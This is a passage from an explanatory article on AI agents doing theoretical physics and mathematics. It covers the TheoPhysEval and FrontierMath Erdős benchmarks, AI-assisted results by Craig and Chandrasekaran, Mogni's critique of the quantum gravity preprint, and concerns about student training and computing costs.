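The choice of problems may matter too, but it isn't clear that TheoPhysEval is the harder test. Zhu and colleagues compare their challenges to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student, and Chandra and colleagues describe their problems in almost the same terms. No group of physicists has attempted both sets. If the sets are about equally hard, there isn't much left to explain.

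### What comes before the calculation

A physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project. Before that, someone has to build a theory, decide which questions about it matter, and turn one of those questions into a calculation that can be done.

The black string problem (10d) shows how much of this an agent can skip. Physicists had already developed holography, asked whether the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing, and realised that comparing the areas of two surfaces would give the answer. The prompt names both surfaces, so the agent didn't have to discover which calculation to do, though the calculation itself was still difficult.

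Often the original question turns out to be too hard, and a good researcher finds a related one that is easier and just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say current agents are not good at changing direction in this way.

Sous gives a famous example of such a change. Near a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, the regions that fluctuate together grow in size as

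ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν)

where T_c is the transition temperature. Physicists wanted to know ν in three dimensions, where the calculation was very hard. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher used the fact that the problem becomes simple in four dimensions. They treated the number of dimensions as 4 − ε, as if ε could be any small number, and worked out corrections in powers of ε. For the simplest model of a magnet, the series begins

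ν = 1/2 + ε/12 + 7ε²/162 + …

Setting ε = 1 brings the problem back to three dimensions and gives ν ≈ 0.627. The accepted value is about 0.630.

TheoPhysEval tests work like calculating the coefficients 1/12 and 7/162, but not the step that made the calculation possible, which was thinking of a world with 3.99 dimensions.

Chandra and colleagues also find that agents lack "taste", the rough agreement among physicists about which problems are interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find dull. Sous had similar trouble within a single project. He writes that over a week of work on a hard problem, agents drift, forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next useful step.

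Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions, based on their own experience and conversations. They say they can't quantify them and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Some evidence also points the other way. TPBench cites a study in which experts on language technology rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. The study was in a different field, and novel ideas aren't always interesting, but it suggests that researchers could test taste.

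A lack of taste can't be the whole problem, either, because the agents in Welleck's *Into the Unknown* failed to write a single satisfactory paper even though scientists supplied the research ideas.

How much skill at calculation matters depends on the kind of physics. Daniel Harlow, who works on black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, told an interviewer that most of the work in his field is deciding what to do. By the time he can start calculating, he may have done 95% of the work. Taken literally, this means a perfect, instant calculator would make him only about 5% faster. The benefit is probably greater than that, because a physicist who can calculate quickly can also try many more ideas. In fields where the questions are already clear and the calculations take months, the gain would be far larger.

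### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The clearest figures on unsolved problems come from mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, gave five models 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or made popular. All were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty.

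A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. An early version of Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. One was a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that for a set of n numbers, the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

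The results also suggest that luck was not the main limit. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never resolved.

The same model got 98% on TheoPhysEval for $2.33 a problem and 3% on these conjectures with up to $300 for each. On TheoPhysEval, it could rely on methods that had already worked in a similar case, but nobody knows in advance which method will work on an open conjecture, or even whether the conjecture is true.

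But mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for physics, and the comparison is unfair to Astra in some ways. Bloom chose some of the hardest problems on his list, many of which mathematicians had worked on for decades. A typical open question in physics might be much easier. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, so it could fail even with a correct argument if Lean's library lacked a standard result the argument needed. And $300 is not much to spend on a famous problem. AI systems using other methods and larger efforts have since solved problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

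Mathematics is easier for an agent in another way, because each conjecture is a precise statement and a computer can check conclusively whether a proof is correct. An open question in physics may not yet have a precise form, and a theory without contradictions can still be wrong about nature. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even in mathematics, their test covers solving problems but not finding them.

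### New physics results from AI

In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Several results from that autumn test that claim.

The best candidates for work done by AI alone came from Anthropic on 17 November. According to Huxiu, Claude settled a question about a simplified universe that fills with hot gas and, above a critical temperature, forms a black hole. Physicists wanted to know whether the change is abrupt or gradual in the equivalent quantum theory without gravity. Others had set out the calculation in 2003, but it was so laborious that nobody had finished it. Several copies of Claude worked through it as a team, repeating each step independently and comparing their results, and found that the change is abrupt. Claude also found the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe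 with two dimensions of space, using a method from the study of how spheres pack together.

Both results answered questions that had been open for years, but physicists had already stated those questions clearly and, for the black hole transition, had listed the calculation. Anthropic said that neither result directly describes our universe. The results extend what TheoPhysEval showed to much longer calculations, but they aren't evidence that an agent can pick a good question.

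OpenAI's largest result in this area was closer to mathematics. In late October it announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the Standard Model of particle physics, in four dimensions. The proof passed a formal check in Lean. Critics said OpenAI was wrong to call this half of a famous prize problem, because the official rules exclude such weak existence proofs. Many physicists were unmoved because experiments had convinced them decades ago that the theory works.

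### Craig's lattice construction

Nathaniel Craig is a physicist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara who also works for OpenAI. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) addresses a gap in the definition of the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and three of the four forces.

Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by adding up smaller and smaller corrections. To define the theory without these approximations, they want to put it on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous spacetime. This works well for the strong nuclear force. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and lattice methods tend to spoil either that difference or gauge invariance, a symmetry the theory depends on.

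A method called overlap fermions keeps left- and right-handed particles separate, but it leaves a phase, e^(iφ), undetermined in the rule for summing over all possible particle fields. The angle φ has to change smoothly and consistently as the force fields on the grid change. Martin Lüscher showed how to choose φ for forces like electromagnetism, but his method doesn't directly apply to the more complicated weak and strong forces.

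Craig's paper solves this by comparing the original grid with finer and finer ones. Suppose the force fields change gradually and then return to where they started. On the original grid, this round trip multiplies the rule by some phase T₀, and on the finer grids by T₁, T₂ and so on. Each comparison gives the ratio between one grid and the next. When the ratios are multiplied together, everything in the middle cancels:

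(T₀/T₁) × (T₁/T₂) × … × (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₀/Tₙ

On very fine grids Tₙ approaches 1, so the product approaches T₀, the phase that φ must compensate for. The procedure converges because the charges of the Standard Model particles balance so that the largest terms cancel.

Craig's acknowledgements give an unusually clear account of who did what:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Initial strategy | Craig proposed extending Lüscher's result by refining the grid |
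| Revising the strategy | Craig, Astra and outside experts, over several rounds |
| Final proof | Led by Astra |
| Writing | Craig wrote some sections and extensively rewrote Astra's proof |
| Checks | Craig and colleagues proposed them and Astra carried them out |

The checks included a Lean version of the main argument, a similar construction in two dimensions and a second derivation by a different route. Lean accepted the formal proofs, but it was also AI agents that checked whether the formal statements matched the written ones. Craig cautions that a lot can go wrong in physics besides faulty logic. The construction is a theoretical result that doesn't yet give physicists a practical way to run simulations, and nobody has shown that it leads to a complete theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero.

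This is probably the best case for an important AI contribution to physics. Chandra and colleagues cite it as an example of experts using agents, which is fair, since Craig chose the direction and two specialists, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, advised throughout. But Astra did far more than carry out a calculation someone else had laid out, so the statement about breakthroughs holds only because it is about agents that work alone.

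### Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity preprint

In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford attempts something much more ambitious, a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. Most calculations in quantum gravity start from a fixed spacetime and study small ripples in it, but he proposes a theory that does not need a fixed spacetime. He reports that it reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations.

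Chandrasekaran is the only author, and the overall proposal is presumably his. In the acknowledgements, he credits months of exchanges with Astra for several of the calculations and proofs. Those exchanges used about 400 million tokens, more than ten times what Astra processed on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team and that physicists disagree about whether the theory holds up.

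The most detailed objection appeared within days. Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026) examines the claim that a limited region of spacetime has only finitely many independent quantum states. Chandrasekaran considers light rays that spread out from near one event to the edge of the region, and uses the distance they travel as a kind of clock. Gravitational waves delay the rays, so an upper limit on the clock reading restricts both the size of the region and the gravitational radiation in it. He argues that some states satisfy this limit, but only finitely many.

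Christopher Mogni argues that the preprint establishes neither point. The first problem is that quantum fields fluctuate even without radiation, and these fluctuations also delay the rays. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni shows that the smallest possible delay from an interval of width h grows at least as fast as 1/h. As the intervals shrink, every state's clock reading eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so no states remain.

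The second difficulty is in the counting. Chandrasekaran's argument adds up a contribution from every state and needs the sum to settle on a finite value. But once the region's size has a limit, each state contributes at least some fixed amount c, and at most 1. For d states,

c × d ≤ total ≤ d

so the total is finite only if the number of states is finite, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

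Mogni hasn't shown that the theory is wrong. The full theory might contain effects that cancel the fluctuations, although he conjectures that it doesn't. An independent proof that the sum converges would fix the counting. But until somebody supplies these arguments, the preprint's claim that areas come in discrete steps has no secure basis.

According to Huxiu, other physicists complained that Chandrasekaran had postponed or assumed some of the hardest steps. Lean could check individual derivations, but not whether the assumptions describe gravity. For now, the preprint doesn't count as a breakthrough by either a person or an agent. It does show that an expert working with an agent can produce long technical arguments faster than other experts can check them, which is a new problem for physicists.

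### Training students and paying for computing

Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first research projects, because a student could finish with a small original result. Chandra and colleagues advise supervisors to stop assigning such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem, not to get the answer.

Learning to do these calculations will still matter, because somebody has to judge the agents' work. A physicist who had never adapted a calculation by hand might not have noticed that two agents used the wrong formulas on the black string problem. But it will be harder to persuade students to spend a year on something an agent can do overnight, especially when a small result attracts less attention than it used to. In the first ten months of 2026, physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the preprint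 server arXiv than in the same months of 2025. Annual growth had not exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years.

Some supervisors are already holding back. Huxiu reports that Raju has paused taking on new doctoral students.

The authors also worry about access. Theoretical physics has always been cheaper than experimental work, which has helped researchers at poorer institutions compete. The test's problems cost little to solve, but the authors expect more advanced ones to need more resources.

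FrontierMath Erdős gives an idea of the possible costs. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of resolving one of their conjectures at roughly $10,000. The attempts that led to Astra's five resolutions cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per success. Chandrasekaran's project was much cheaper. At Astra's average price per token on TheoPhysEval, the project's 400 million tokens would cost about $1,200. That is a small expense for a well-funded group, but more than many students could pay themselves.

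Access to the model may be a barrier as well as money. Craig and Chandrasekaran both work for the company that makes Astra. The model had been on sale for less than three months when Chandrasekaran's preprint appeared, so he probably started using it before most other physicists could.
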